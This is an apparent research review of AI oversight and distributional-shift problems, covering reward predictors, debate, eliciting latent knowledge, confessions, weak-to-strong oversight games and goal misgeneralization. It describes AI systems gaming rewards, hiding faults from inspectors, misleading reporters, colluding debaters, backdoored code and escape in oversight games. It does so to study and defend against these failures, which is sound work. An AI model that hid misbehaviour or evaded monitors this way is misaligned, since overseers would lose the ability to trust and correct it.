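A good predictor would find easily observed signals that stand in for the one that takes more effort to get. The robot might learn that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches the result of a detailed inspection, and later that the amount of visible dirt usually predicts the owner's answer. It would also have to learn when these signals fail, such as when it sweeps dirt under the rug and the owner's reaction no longer predicts the result of the inspection. Amodei and colleagues expected the robot to avoid doing this, and thought the method might even encourage agents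 to be open about what they had done. Their argument depends on the inspector looking under the rug. If the detailed inspection misses the dirt, the robot gets full reward for hiding it, which is the problem MIRI's agenda calls informed oversight.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning can reduce the number of judgements people need to make. A top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as which room to clean, and passes the work to sub-agents, which may delegate further. People need to judge only the broad decisions, while each sub-agent receives frequent rewards from the agent above it for completing its part. Amodei and colleagues noted that the sub-agents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent might not serve people's.

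"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions distant supervision, in which people give information about the system's decisions as a whole instead of rating them one by one. For example, a person might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested experiments that were easy to start. Researchers could reveal the reward in a random 10% of pole-balancing episodes, then move on to Atari games, where an agent might learn from a few direct rewards and the score on the screen. In a harder version, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

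### An action and a report

Taylor and colleagues took their main proposal from Christiano. The system produces an action along with a report that helps the overseer evaluate the action. If the system writes a novel, for example, the report could list the books that the novel refers to or copies from.

Training such a system is hard because the two outputs can conflict. Suppose a copied novel earns 10 points if nobody notices the copying and 0 if the report reveals it. A system that maximizes its total reward will hide the copying unless an honest report earns at least 10 points more than a misleading one. Rewarding honest reports also requires someone who can tell which reports are misleading.

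A more fundamental problem is what form the report should take. A list of books would reveal plagiarism but not a message hidden in a picture, and a report designed to reveal both might still miss a third offence that its designer hadn't thought of. Taylor and colleagues didn't know what kind of report would be open-ended enough to cover all three. A report in plain prose could describe any offence, but the overseer would then have to judge whether it was complete, which is nearly as hard as judging the action itself.

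MIRI's agenda described transparency research, which tries to show why a system makes its decisions, as a good first step. But none of that research yet dealt with highly capable systems that might manipulate their supervisors.

An early attempt at the problem, *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, looked for rewards under which plagiarism would never be worthwhile. It also suggested a general rule forbidding any action that some explanation would show to be worse than it first appeared. This rule covers offences nobody has listed, but only if somebody can find the explanation.

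### Comparing short clips

Learned reward predictors were the first of these remedies to produce impressive results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others from OpenAI and DeepMind used them to train agents that had no access to the true reward. Christiano and Amodei had both co-written Concrete Problems, which the 2017 paper cites. It does not cite the MIRI agenda.

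Their method runs three processes at once. The agent acts in a game or simulation. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network learns a reward function that explains the person's choices, and the agent trains on that reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the network's estimate of the chance that the person prefers clip 1 is:

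P(clip 1 preferred) = e^R₁ / ( e^R₁ + e^R₂ )

If the predicted rewards for two clips differ by 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring clip is 73%. If they differ by 3, it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and mostly asked people to compare pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had recommended this kind of method, called active learning, but in some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

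On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent outperformed the same kind of learner trained on the true reward, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert, it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

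People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari experiment cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further would bring little benefit.

They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. People could recognise a good backflip even though they had no formula for one and couldn't have demonstrated one with the robot's body.

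The method therefore made great progress on scalable oversight in its original sense, although people had to keep judging clips throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies. Developers later used the same procedure to train language models, with written answers instead of clips. The method does much less for informed oversight, because the reward predictor can only learn what people can see.

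### Agents that help with judging

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), by a team mostly from DeepMind, cited both 2016 lists. It proposed recursive reward modelling for harder tasks. The user first trains an agent, A₁, on tasks they can judge unaided. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent, A₂, which in turn helps the user judge A₃'s work.

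In the main example from Leike and colleagues, the user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and comment on the prose. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the user can train the assistants in the same way. Leike and colleagues also considered tasks that people can't judge however much time they have, such as writing machine code or predicting how a new gene will affect an ecosystem. Their proposal is therefore meant to address both of the 2016 problems.

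It assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Taylor and colleagues had pointed out that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. Both can be true. For example, a reader can usually recognise a dull novel without being able to write a good one, but may not notice that an excellent novel is plagiarised.

An assistant that checks for plagiarism would help, but only if someone thought to train one. Leike and colleagues warned that if the assistants neglect any aspect of the result, the new agent may change that aspect in undesirable ways. The form of the report raises the same problem. They suggested training one agent to divide up the work of evaluation and another to point out what the division had missed.

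Leike and colleagues also left open, as a question for research, whether errors accumulate. If each agent in a chain preserved 95% of what the user wanted, ten steps would preserve only about 60%. If training could correct small mistakes at each step, one could argue by mathematical induction that the whole chain was safe.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two agents to argue against each other in front of a human judge. Each agent answers a question, and then they take turns making short statements. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent learns to win as often as it can, which gives an opponent a strong incentive to find the explanation that reveals a bad action.

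In their example, Alice and Bob advise the judge on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Without the debate, the judge might not have thought of passports. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that only experiments could show where this is true.

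A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The judge can't count them all, but Bob can ask Alice how many fall in each half of the range. At least one of her answers must be wrong, so Bob picks a half she got wrong and asks the same question about it. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

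Irving and colleagues used this kind of argument to compare debate with other training methods. If one agent proposes a solution and a judge checks it, the method can handle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If two agents debate perfectly before an equally limited judge, the method can handle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The researchers called this an analogy, since real agents don't play perfectly and people don't judge like algorithms.

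Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters could see an image, while the judge, a neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater had to argue for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels and could not lie about them. The table shows how often the judge was right.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar must commit to a claim |
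|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to an answer in advance accounts for much of the improvement, since a liar that can change its answer only has to cause a mistake of any kind. Most of the remaining successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest debater could not show that part of an 8 was missing.

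This is encouraging but limited evidence. The debaters chose their pixels by searching through possible games, with full access to the judge, and Irving and colleagues had decided which debater would be honest. The experiment therefore showed that honesty usually wins this game, but it did not show that agents trained on debates become honest. The same group also played a similar game informally with people. Each debater could reveal one pixel of a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the group found lying extremely difficult.

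Debate mainly addresses the problem of informed oversight, because it is meant for questions that the judge could not answer alone. Irving and colleagues treated the amount of human time needed as a separate problem and suggested solving it with a learned model of the judge, as in the work on clips. Their worries are also mostly about whether people can judge well. People may believe whatever they want to hear, or fail to follow a debate about the one faulty step in a proof of several thousand pages.

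Irving and colleagues' original theory of debate placed no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might have needed an impractical amount of it to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side has the advantage even if its computing time is limited. In 2025 the same three proposed a form of debate meant to stop a dishonest side from winning by obfuscation. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that some of this theory requires observing facts that are supposed to be hidden, and that some of it analyses a game invented only for training. It instead studies how superintelligent debaters would play the game the system actually gives them.

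### Asking a model what it knows

A debate reveals a hidden fault only if one of the agents mentions it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked whether training could make a model directly report what it knows. They illustrated the problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond.

An AI system controls the vault's locks and sensors. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences look good because the diamond is safe, and others because somebody has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly when there is tampering, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that the tampering will happen.

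The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", and to train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's knowledge, while the human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

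More labels of the same kind would not help, because the honest reporter and the human simulator disagree only in cases where people would give the wrong label. Wrong labels can even do harm, since the human simulator reproduces people's mistakes and would therefore score better in training. Eliciting latent knowledge is thus a form of informed oversight and has little to do with how much feedback people can provide.

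It is also close to MIRI's sandwich problem, and Christiano and colleagues list environmental goals among the related problems their work might help solve. They give MIRI's researchers significant credit for working on such questions much earlier. Christiano and colleagues had also considered Taylor and colleagues' idea of features that change slowly. They sympathised with the intuition but hadn't been able to turn it into a promising approach.

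The Alignment Research Center then ran a prize for proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that would reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same, while the direct translator's answer depends on what really happened. But a dishonest reporter can also vary its answers by picking at random among the events that a person would consider consistent with the video.

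For developers who couldn't wait for a solution, Christiano and colleagues recommended training many reporters in different ways and rejecting any plan if even one of them reports tampering. In 2021 they were optimistic that within a year they would either make significant progress or clearly understand why the problem was hard. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account, still describes a plan whose parts may or may not work. One optional part is a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons".

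In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained a version of GPT-5 to write "confessions", a method much closer to MIRI's pairing of an action with a report. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, the model first answers the user and then produces a second output that is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting to cheating on a test or breaking an instruction raises the reward for the confession without lowering the reward for the answer. Rewarding the two outputs separately removes the conflict between them that worried Taylor and colleagues.

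OpenAI also set a format for the report, which eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* describes. The model lists the stated and implied objectives that its answer should have satisfied, says whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. Because the model draws up the list, the designer doesn't have to think of every possible offence. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that GPT-5 practised confessions 25% of the time and trained on ordinary tasks for the rest.

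Another model scores the confessions, and it still has to judge whether each one is honest. OpenAI's method relies on the truth being easier to tell than a convincing lie. Its researchers found some support for this, especially when the misbehaviour was egregious. Their finding is less reassuring for subtle lies, such as the human simulator's report that the diamond is safe.

### Weaker overseers

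Oversight is hard to test because researchers want to know whether people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, but they also need to know the right answers to score the result. Irving and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by giving the debaters information that the judge lacked, so that an agent that "knows more" stands in for one that "thinks better".

Researchers have since run similar tests with language models. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and the people did better than either they or the chatbot had done alone. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others had language models debate questions about stories that the judge had not read, and the debates made both human and machine judges more accurate. Zachary Kenton and others found a similar benefit that year when the debaters had information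 that the judge lacked, but mixed results when they didn't. This suggests that tests in which the debaters only know more than the judge may not show how well debate would work with a superhuman system, whose advantage would be better reasoning.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They set language models against each other in four games. One side, the Guard, is the overseer, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. Every model received a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

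chance that the Guard wins = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400) )

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when it is 400 points behind. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots. In their model, a player's rating in a game stays flat until the player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once further ability brings no benefit.

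The effect of general ability differed between games. In debates about one set of questions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hiding faults in code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did. This was because stronger Houdinis were more likely to write faulty code that worked as planned, not because they concealed the faults better.

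Engels and colleagues used these results to study nested oversight, which resembles the chain of agents in recursive reward modelling. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If a single step across the whole gap has a 50% chance of success and each of two smaller steps has an 80% chance, the two smaller steps are better because their combined chance is 64%. The table shows the calculated success rates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

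| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side from a transcript | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a deliberate fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

These rates are far too low to rely on, and they fall further as the gap grows. The figure for debate is also less impressive than it looks, since a judge guessing at random would pick the correct side of a single debate half the time. But the games are crude substitutes for real oversight. The Wargames result, for example, measures how well a model plays an escaping AI in a story that another model narrates. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and today's may have different strengths as overseers and opponents.

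Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters compete. Two advanced agents might instead cooperate to deceive the judge, and the debate would then offer little protection. Recursive reward modelling has the same weakness if an assistant and the agent it helps to evaluate both try to hide something.

### What "scalable oversight" means now

Engels and colleagues define scalable oversight as the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. Overman and Bayati use the phrase similarly in the title of their paper on restraining a strong agent with weaker overseers. The name comes from Concrete Problems, but the main concern is no longer the time and money that feedback takes. Current work is closer to MIRI's informed oversight, except that the overseer is no longer assumed to be more intelligent than the system. MIRI's examples begin with an overseer who has that advantage and still can't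 judge the system.

The two problems have largely merged in name, but the distinction still matters to a developer deciding whether to collect more feedback. More feedback would have helped Christiano and colleagues' robots, which did better with 1,400 simulated comparisons than with 700. It would not help the owner of the vault, because it would only train the model to predict the owner's beliefs more accurately.

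Solving informed oversight can also make scalable oversight harder. A person who listens to a debate or reads reports from several assistants may judge more accurately than one who glances at the answer, but each judgement takes more time or computing. If judging an answer takes ten times as much computing as producing it, a developer can't practically judge every answer, and needs semi-supervised learning or a reward predictor to learn from a limited number of judgements. Irving and colleagues plan to combine debate with a reward predictor by training a model of the judge.

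Oversight can fail even when evaluation takes few resources and the system isn't deceptive. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents, which would eventually produce an overall assessment of whether a new system is safe. It argues that this assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if none of the agents were trying to sabotage the work. Confessions and reporters are of limited use here, because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected.

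## Distributional shift and inductive ambiguity identification

Both 2016 lists include a problem about systems that fail to detect when their training has not prepared them for a case. Amodei and colleagues describe distributional shift using two probability distributions. A system learns from cases drawn from p₀ and then meets cases drawn from p*, and its designers usually have many labelled examples from p₀ and few or none from p*. Amodei and colleagues want the system to perform well on p* most of the time, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A cleaning robot that has never seen a pet, for example, might try to wash one with soap.

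Several rules that a system might learn can fit all the training data and still give different answers in a new case. In inductive ambiguity identification, the system should ask only about such cases. Taylor and colleagues claimed that the technical challenge is the same as in distributional shift, but noted that their problem also includes cases where the data are insufficient to determine the right reward, which Amodei and colleagues put under scalable oversight.

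### When the two problems come apart

When a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings fails on noisy ones, the right output is still clear, because it is whatever the speaker said. The system lacks a skill, and asking the user what they meant by "transcribe" would not supply it. MIRI's claim could still hold if every possible mapping from sounds to words counted as a rule, because many such mappings agree on clean speech and differ on noisy speech. But then almost every new input would be ambiguous, and the system would have to ask the user for clarification constantly.

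Ambiguity can also arise without any shift. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever they are present, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either patron is. Suppose the regulars are Ann, Bob, Cy and Dan, and a fight breaks out when only Ann and Bob are in. Either Ann or Bob could have started it, and either Cy or Dan could be the peacemaker. If Ann and Dan come in the next night, the owner can't predict whether there will be a fight, even though it is an ordinary night with the usual customers.

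The two problems coincide when the new inputs are also the ones on which the rules disagree. MIRI's example is a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it had learned to measure brightness. A picture of an American tank in sunshine is unlike anything in the training data, and classifying it by tank type would produce a different label from classifying it by brightness.

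The tank story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces it through decades of retellings, in which the network detects brightness, the angle of the shadows or a difference in how the film was developed, and finds no original source. The story probably began with a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about some early research, though the training pictures in that research had avoided the problem. *Detecting Tanks* points out that even the 1992 text MIRI cites calls the story a legend. One better-documented case involves a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to look for the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who matter most.

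### Reweighting, partial models and unlabelled errors

Several of the methods that Amodei and colleagues reviewed assume covariate shift, in which some inputs become more or less common but the right answer to any given input stays the same:

p₀(y given x) = p*(y given x)

If this holds, a designer can correct for the change by importance weighting, which weights each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x). For example, if 10% of a speech recogniser's training recordings are noisy but 50% are noisy in use, each noisy training recording gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each quiet one gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the error rate is 30% on noisy speech and 2% on quiet speech, the unweighted average over the training recordings is 4.8%. The weighted average is 16%, which is the error rate in use.

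The method becomes less reliable as the two distributions diverge. If only one training recording in 10,000 were noisy, each noisy recording would have a weight of 5,000, and a handful of them would decide the result. If none were noisy, there would be nothing to weight. The tank detector has this problem because its training set contains no American tank in sunshine. Covariate shift still holds, since the right label for a given picture never changes. Amodei and colleagues also worried that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new distribution, so it can fail without anyone noticing.

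Partially specified models assume less. In one example from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the designer assumes that an outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise that averages zero for every input, and nothing else about the noise. This is enough to recover the right weights, which stay right even if the mix of inputs changes. For instance, if a courier company's trips take three minutes per kilometre, plus delays that average zero at every distance, the company could learn the time per kilometre from short trips and use it to predict long ones. Econometricians have many tools of this kind, but Amodei and colleagues weren't sure whether these tools would extend to anything as complicated as modern machine learning.

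A designer can also try only to estimate the system's error rate without labels, rather than make it predict well. This may be possible even when the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, since the estimate then only has to be high. It requires some assumption about the errors, such as independence. Suppose two detectors are equally accurate, better than chance, and make independent mistakes in choosing between two labels. If each is right with probability a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². A designer who sees them agree on 82% of unlabelled pictures can infer that each is right 90% of the time. But if both detectors had learned brightness, they would agree on every picture, and the designer would infer from the same calculation that both are always right.

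The most practical suggestion in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was to train on many different distributions and hope the resulting model works on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found that this worked in speech recognition. Amodei and colleagues still wanted tests on data quite unlike any of the training sets, and a system that could recognize such data. They noted that an agent has options a classifier lacks, such as moving closer to someone it can't hear or trying a risky chemical reaction on a small scale first.

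### Keeping several hypotheses

Taylor and colleagues preferred methods that keep more than one explanation of the data. An ordinary neural network settles on a single explanation and is often overconfident about it. An active learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and asks for labels that would rule some of them out. In the tank case, it might search unlabelled photographs for an American tank in sunshine and ask for its label. But most guarantees for active learning assume either very simple hypotheses or test cases from a distribution the learner could sample in training. The Soviets could break the second assumption by disguising their tanks once they learned of the detector.

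Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one. For each possible label, the method compares the new case, with that label, to the earlier cases and discards the label if the new case would be among the strangest 5%. The remaining set contains the right label about 95% of the time, so an ambiguous picture should produce a set with both kinds of tank. The 95% rate depends on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information, and this fails if the weather in the photographs changes after training. Taylor and colleagues also thought that 95% was not good enough, as about 50 of the sets for 1,000 pictures would leave out the right label.

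They were more hopeful about "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the framework from which the bar example comes. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. When all the survivors agree about a new case, it answers. When they disagree, it outputs "I don't know" and somebody tells it the right label. With two hypotheses, the tank case goes as follows:

| Picture | Answer by tank type | Answer by brightness | What the learner does |
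|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, cloudy | American | American | Answers "American" |
| Soviet tank, sunny | Soviet | Soviet | Answers "Soviet" |
| American tank, sunny | American | Soviet | Asks, and drops brightness |
| Soviet tank, cloudy | Soviet | (ruled out) | Answers "Soviet" |

Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis. If the set H is finite and the labels contain no errors, the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions, which is one question here and at most 999 for a set of 1,000. It never gives a wrong answer, even if an adversary chooses the cases. This is the best argument for MIRI's claim that the two problems are one, because a learner that handles ambiguity this way doesn't need to detect whether the distribution has shifted.

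The guarantee holds only if one of the hypotheses is right. Suppose the user really wants to know which army is operating the tank, and American soldiers drive a captured Soviet tank past the camera on a sunny day. Both hypotheses predict "Soviet", so the learner outputs "Soviet" without requesting a label. The problem would be detected only if a later label eliminated every hypothesis. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxed the requirement, but Taylor and colleagues pointed out that the number of labels could then grow exponentially with the number of input variables, even for simple linear rules.

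A learner that never guesses can also need to ask a great many questions. For example, Li and colleagues consider rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to all hold. With 40 possible conditions, a learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a million questions. By 2016, efficient KWIK methods existed only for small or simple sets of hypotheses, and nobody had one for neural networks.

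### Few mistakes or none

The two groups chose different tools partly because they wanted different guarantees. Suppose a detector classifies a million pictures with 99.9% accuracy and is calibrated, meaning that when it reports 90% confidence it is right 90% of the time. This would meet both of Amodei and colleagues' aims. They proposed a modest version as an experiment, a speech recogniser that stays calibrated on noisy and accented speech even if its transcriptions get worse. But the picture detector would still make 1,000 mistakes, which would not satisfy Taylor and colleagues, who had in mind systems for which one mistake could be catastrophic.

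KWIK learning comes close to the standard of no significant mistakes only in ideal conditions. When observations are noisy, Li and colleagues allow a small probability that the whole run fails. By their formula, even estimating a biased coin's probability of heads to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 185 flips.

### Conservative concepts

MIRI suggested using the same methods for another of its eight problems, conservative concepts. The system that made tiny screwdrivers had too broad a concept of a screwdriver, and it produced inputs unlike the training set by searching for cheap objects that the classifier would accept. Training the classifier on some of these odd objects helps, but people may find them hard to label, and current networks still accept new odd objects afterward.

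Taylor and colleagues proposed counting something as a screwdriver only if it is unambiguously one. Suppose all the examples are between 10 and 40 centimetres long. Two hypotheses that fit them are "a handle and a shaft, of any size" and "a handle and a shaft, 10 to 40 centimetres long". A new 20-centimetre screwdriver fits both hypotheses, but a 1-centimetre one fits only the first, so the system doesn't build it.

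A third hypothesis also fits: that only the 10,000 objects in the training set are screwdrivers. If the system keeps this hypothesis, no new object is unambiguously a screwdriver, so it can't make any. The designer has to exclude the hypothesis by hand, because no training data can rule it out. Conservative concepts therefore share the weakness of KWIK learning, which is that the set of hypotheses has to contain the right one, but the set also has to leave out the most restrictive ones. Taylor and colleagues were not sure that a natural middle ground exists.

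They also considered training one network to make objects and another to tell them apart from the real examples. But a system may be much better at spotting differences than at avoiding them. For example, if the first network can't match the exact shade of paint on the original screwdriver handles, the second will be able to tell that every screwdriver it makes is a copy.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

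Researchers have since measured how much ordinary distributional shift reduces accuracy. In 2021 Pang Wei Koh and others published WILDS, a collection of tests based on shifts that happen in real use. On one of them, a network that looked for tumours in tissue slides was right 93% of the time on new images from the hospitals it had trained on and 70% on images from another hospital. Methods designed to close such gaps have often helped less than hoped. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which these methods hardly beat ordinary training on images.

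In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skill in a new situation but uses it to pursue the wrong goal, whereas a network that misreads slides from a new hospital has lost some of its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids monsters and pits to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it ran past the coin and stopped at the far wall. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

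In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then put it in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so the reward didn't determine which choice was right. The kind of agent MIRI wanted would have asked which object to find.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a different case, in which an agent misgeneralized even though its training data were not ambiguous. The agent earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It was trained in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. In training it had received reward for eating apples but never for picking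 up shields, so a learner that tracked which reward rules fitted its experience would have found no ambiguity to ask about. The agent misgeneralized because collecting shields had been good enough in training, and an agent trained on 100-step episodes did not have the problem.

This kind of failure can be worse than incompetence. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot efficiently and collected one penalty after another, although it could see them.

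*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to define a type of distributional shift. It calls a game level distinguishing if an agent that pursues a particular proxy goal as well as possible can do badly there by the true goal. A proxy-distinguishing shift occurs when such levels are rarer in training than in use.

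This definition best explains how the two 2016 problems fit together. Changing the colour of the maze walls is a shift, but it creates no risk of this kind if the same path still serves both goals. Moving the cheese may change very little on the screen and still mean that pursuing one goal does nothing to achieve the other. Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the maximum score is 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so a training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may well produce that agent. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same agent can lose nearly the entire score.

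In their experiments, a simulated mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner even when the cheese wasn't there, until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried methods that look for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the first maze, these methods all worked when 1% of the levels had the cheese outside the corner. The most advanced version worked in every environment and at every proportion of such unusual levels above zero that they tried, down to one in 100,000, but it was given the best possible score for each level. When it had to estimate that score, it did worse than standard training in a harder game with keys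 and chests.

They also assumed that the reward is correct in the rare levels. That is easy to arrange for cheese in a maze, but in the yellow gem case the correct reward is missing, so somebody has to be asked for it.

### Asking which goal was meant

An agent that can ask for help has to recognise when it needs it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let the CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move whenever it was uncertain, by any of five measures. Asking improved its results, but the agent mostly asked after it had run into the far wall with no coin in sight. It rarely asked when it came across the coin in the middle of a level, the only thing that had changed since training. They then added a detector for unusual images, which did better, but no better than asking at random moments.

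The reason seems to be that the agent had no concept of a coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels themselves to decide when the agent should ask for help. The controller that saw the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which saw only the agent's internal representation of the screen, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It seemed to be reacting to ledges, where coins often lay. The agent can't be unsure whether its goal is to reach the coin or to go right if its representation doesn't contain the coin. KWIK learning has the same problem when the true hypothesis is missing from its set.

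*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces DivDis, a method that deliberately trains a network to learn several alternative classifiers. The network has several outputs, called heads. Training makes all the heads fit the labelled data while keeping their predictions on unlabelled examples from the new situation as close to statistically independent as possible. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn to classify the animal and another the background. Rewarding disagreement alone would not work as well, because two heads could use the same feature and give opposite answers. DivDis then selects the pictures on which the heads disagree most, such as a cow in a desert, for labelling, and keeps the most accurate head. When the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, DivDis with 4 new labels outperformed two methods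 that retrained the network on 128.

Armstrong and colleagues applied a similar idea to CoinRun with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. Their agent gathered images, without receiving any reward, from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, then formed two hypotheses about what it had been rewarded for. A person looked at one picture for each hypothesis and chose the coin. The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 new levels.

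| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses equally | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The human supplied a single bit of information, though the agent also needed 100,000 steps of further training on the chosen hypothesis. The improvement is real but comes from one simple game, and outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm. Both ACE and DivDis also require a sample of the new situation in advance, which is reasonable to expect for hospital slides but much less so for events that nobody has foreseen. Neither method guarantees that the right hypothesis will be among the two.

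### Language models and recognisable tests

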